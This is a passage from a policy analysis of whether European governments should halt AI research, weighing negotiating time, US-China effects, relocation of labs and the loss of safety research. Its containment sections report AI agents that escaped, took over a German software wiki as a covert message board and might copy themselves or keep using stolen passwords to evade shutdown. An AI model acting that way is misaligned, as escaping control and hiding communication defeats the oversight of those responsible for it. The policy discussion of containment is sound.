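A halt could also give governments time to negotiate. Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, then try hard to reach an international deal. Europe cannot gain much time if a six-week halt delays the frontier by a few days. It could still gain political attention, since a halt with an end date would give ministers from other countries a reason to meet before it expired, and this may matter more than the delay.

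Whether the American or Chinese government would follow Europe's example is much less certain. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that domestic rules can come first and grow into international ones. It also points out that slowing American laboratories would slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer secrets to steal. A halt in Europe would have less of this effect, since Mistral's best model is behind several Chinese ones. DeepMind is the exception, but Google would still have its methods in California.

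Parrack's argument might help persuade Washington. He thinks the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. An American official who accepted this would have less reason to dismiss a European halt as naive. Anthropic's delay is the closest recent example of one participant stopping first. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed Anthropic's calls for guardrails, which is a much smaller commitment than postponing a training run.

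Containing a dangerous system is a better reason for a halt than slowing research worldwide. If the system is running on machines in Surrey or Essonne, the government's aim is to stop it, so Europe's share of world compute does not matter. A-Team Insight accepts that a shutdown could work against a system concentrated in one country's data centres. But even if officers cut the power before the system copied itself elsewhere, it might already have sent instructions to other services, and passwords it held might still work. Operators would therefore also need to cancel its passwords and freeze its queued tasks.

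Such a system could belong to a laboratory outside Europe. Parrack recounts that the OpenAI agents that escaped over the summer also took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Shutting down the wiki's server would have cut off one of the agents' channels, wherever the agents were running. But that would call for a targeted order against one machine, and halting all AI research in Europe would be a very clumsy way to achieve it.

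### Reasons not to

Work that left Europe would continue under another government, perhaps with less supervision. The AI Security Institute can talk to DeepMind's researchers in person in London, but would have less contact with a team that had moved to California. Companies might also choose the Gulf states, where Europe 2031 lists 5 GW of planned capacity in the United Arab Emirates alone. In the short term, most work would go to the companies' existing American sites, which already have the chips, data and colleagues. Outside evaluators already study some research there, so whether oversight decreased would depend on where the work went.

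The longer-term damage to Europe is easier to predict. A company that had lost a month's work in London would hesitate to hire there again. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position. He prefers "pacing", in which governments can speed development up or slow it down. His objection is especially relevant to Europe, whose governments would resume with fewer researchers to regulate and less influence over those elsewhere. But a worse position later might be acceptable if the halt was a response to a system that was about to escape.

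A halt would also stop safety research, which occupied nearly a third of Anthropic's London staff in April. If that research stopped in London while development continued in America, safety work could lose a larger share of its people than capabilities work during the weeks when the government was most worried.

The size of this effect at Google is hard to estimate. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes a plan to move about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind, but does not give their locations. There is also no public count of safety researchers worldwide to compare with London's.

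If ministers exempted safety research from the halt, the exemption would have to cover the AI agents and chips that the researchers use, including those in the United States. Otherwise, the researchers would have little to work with.
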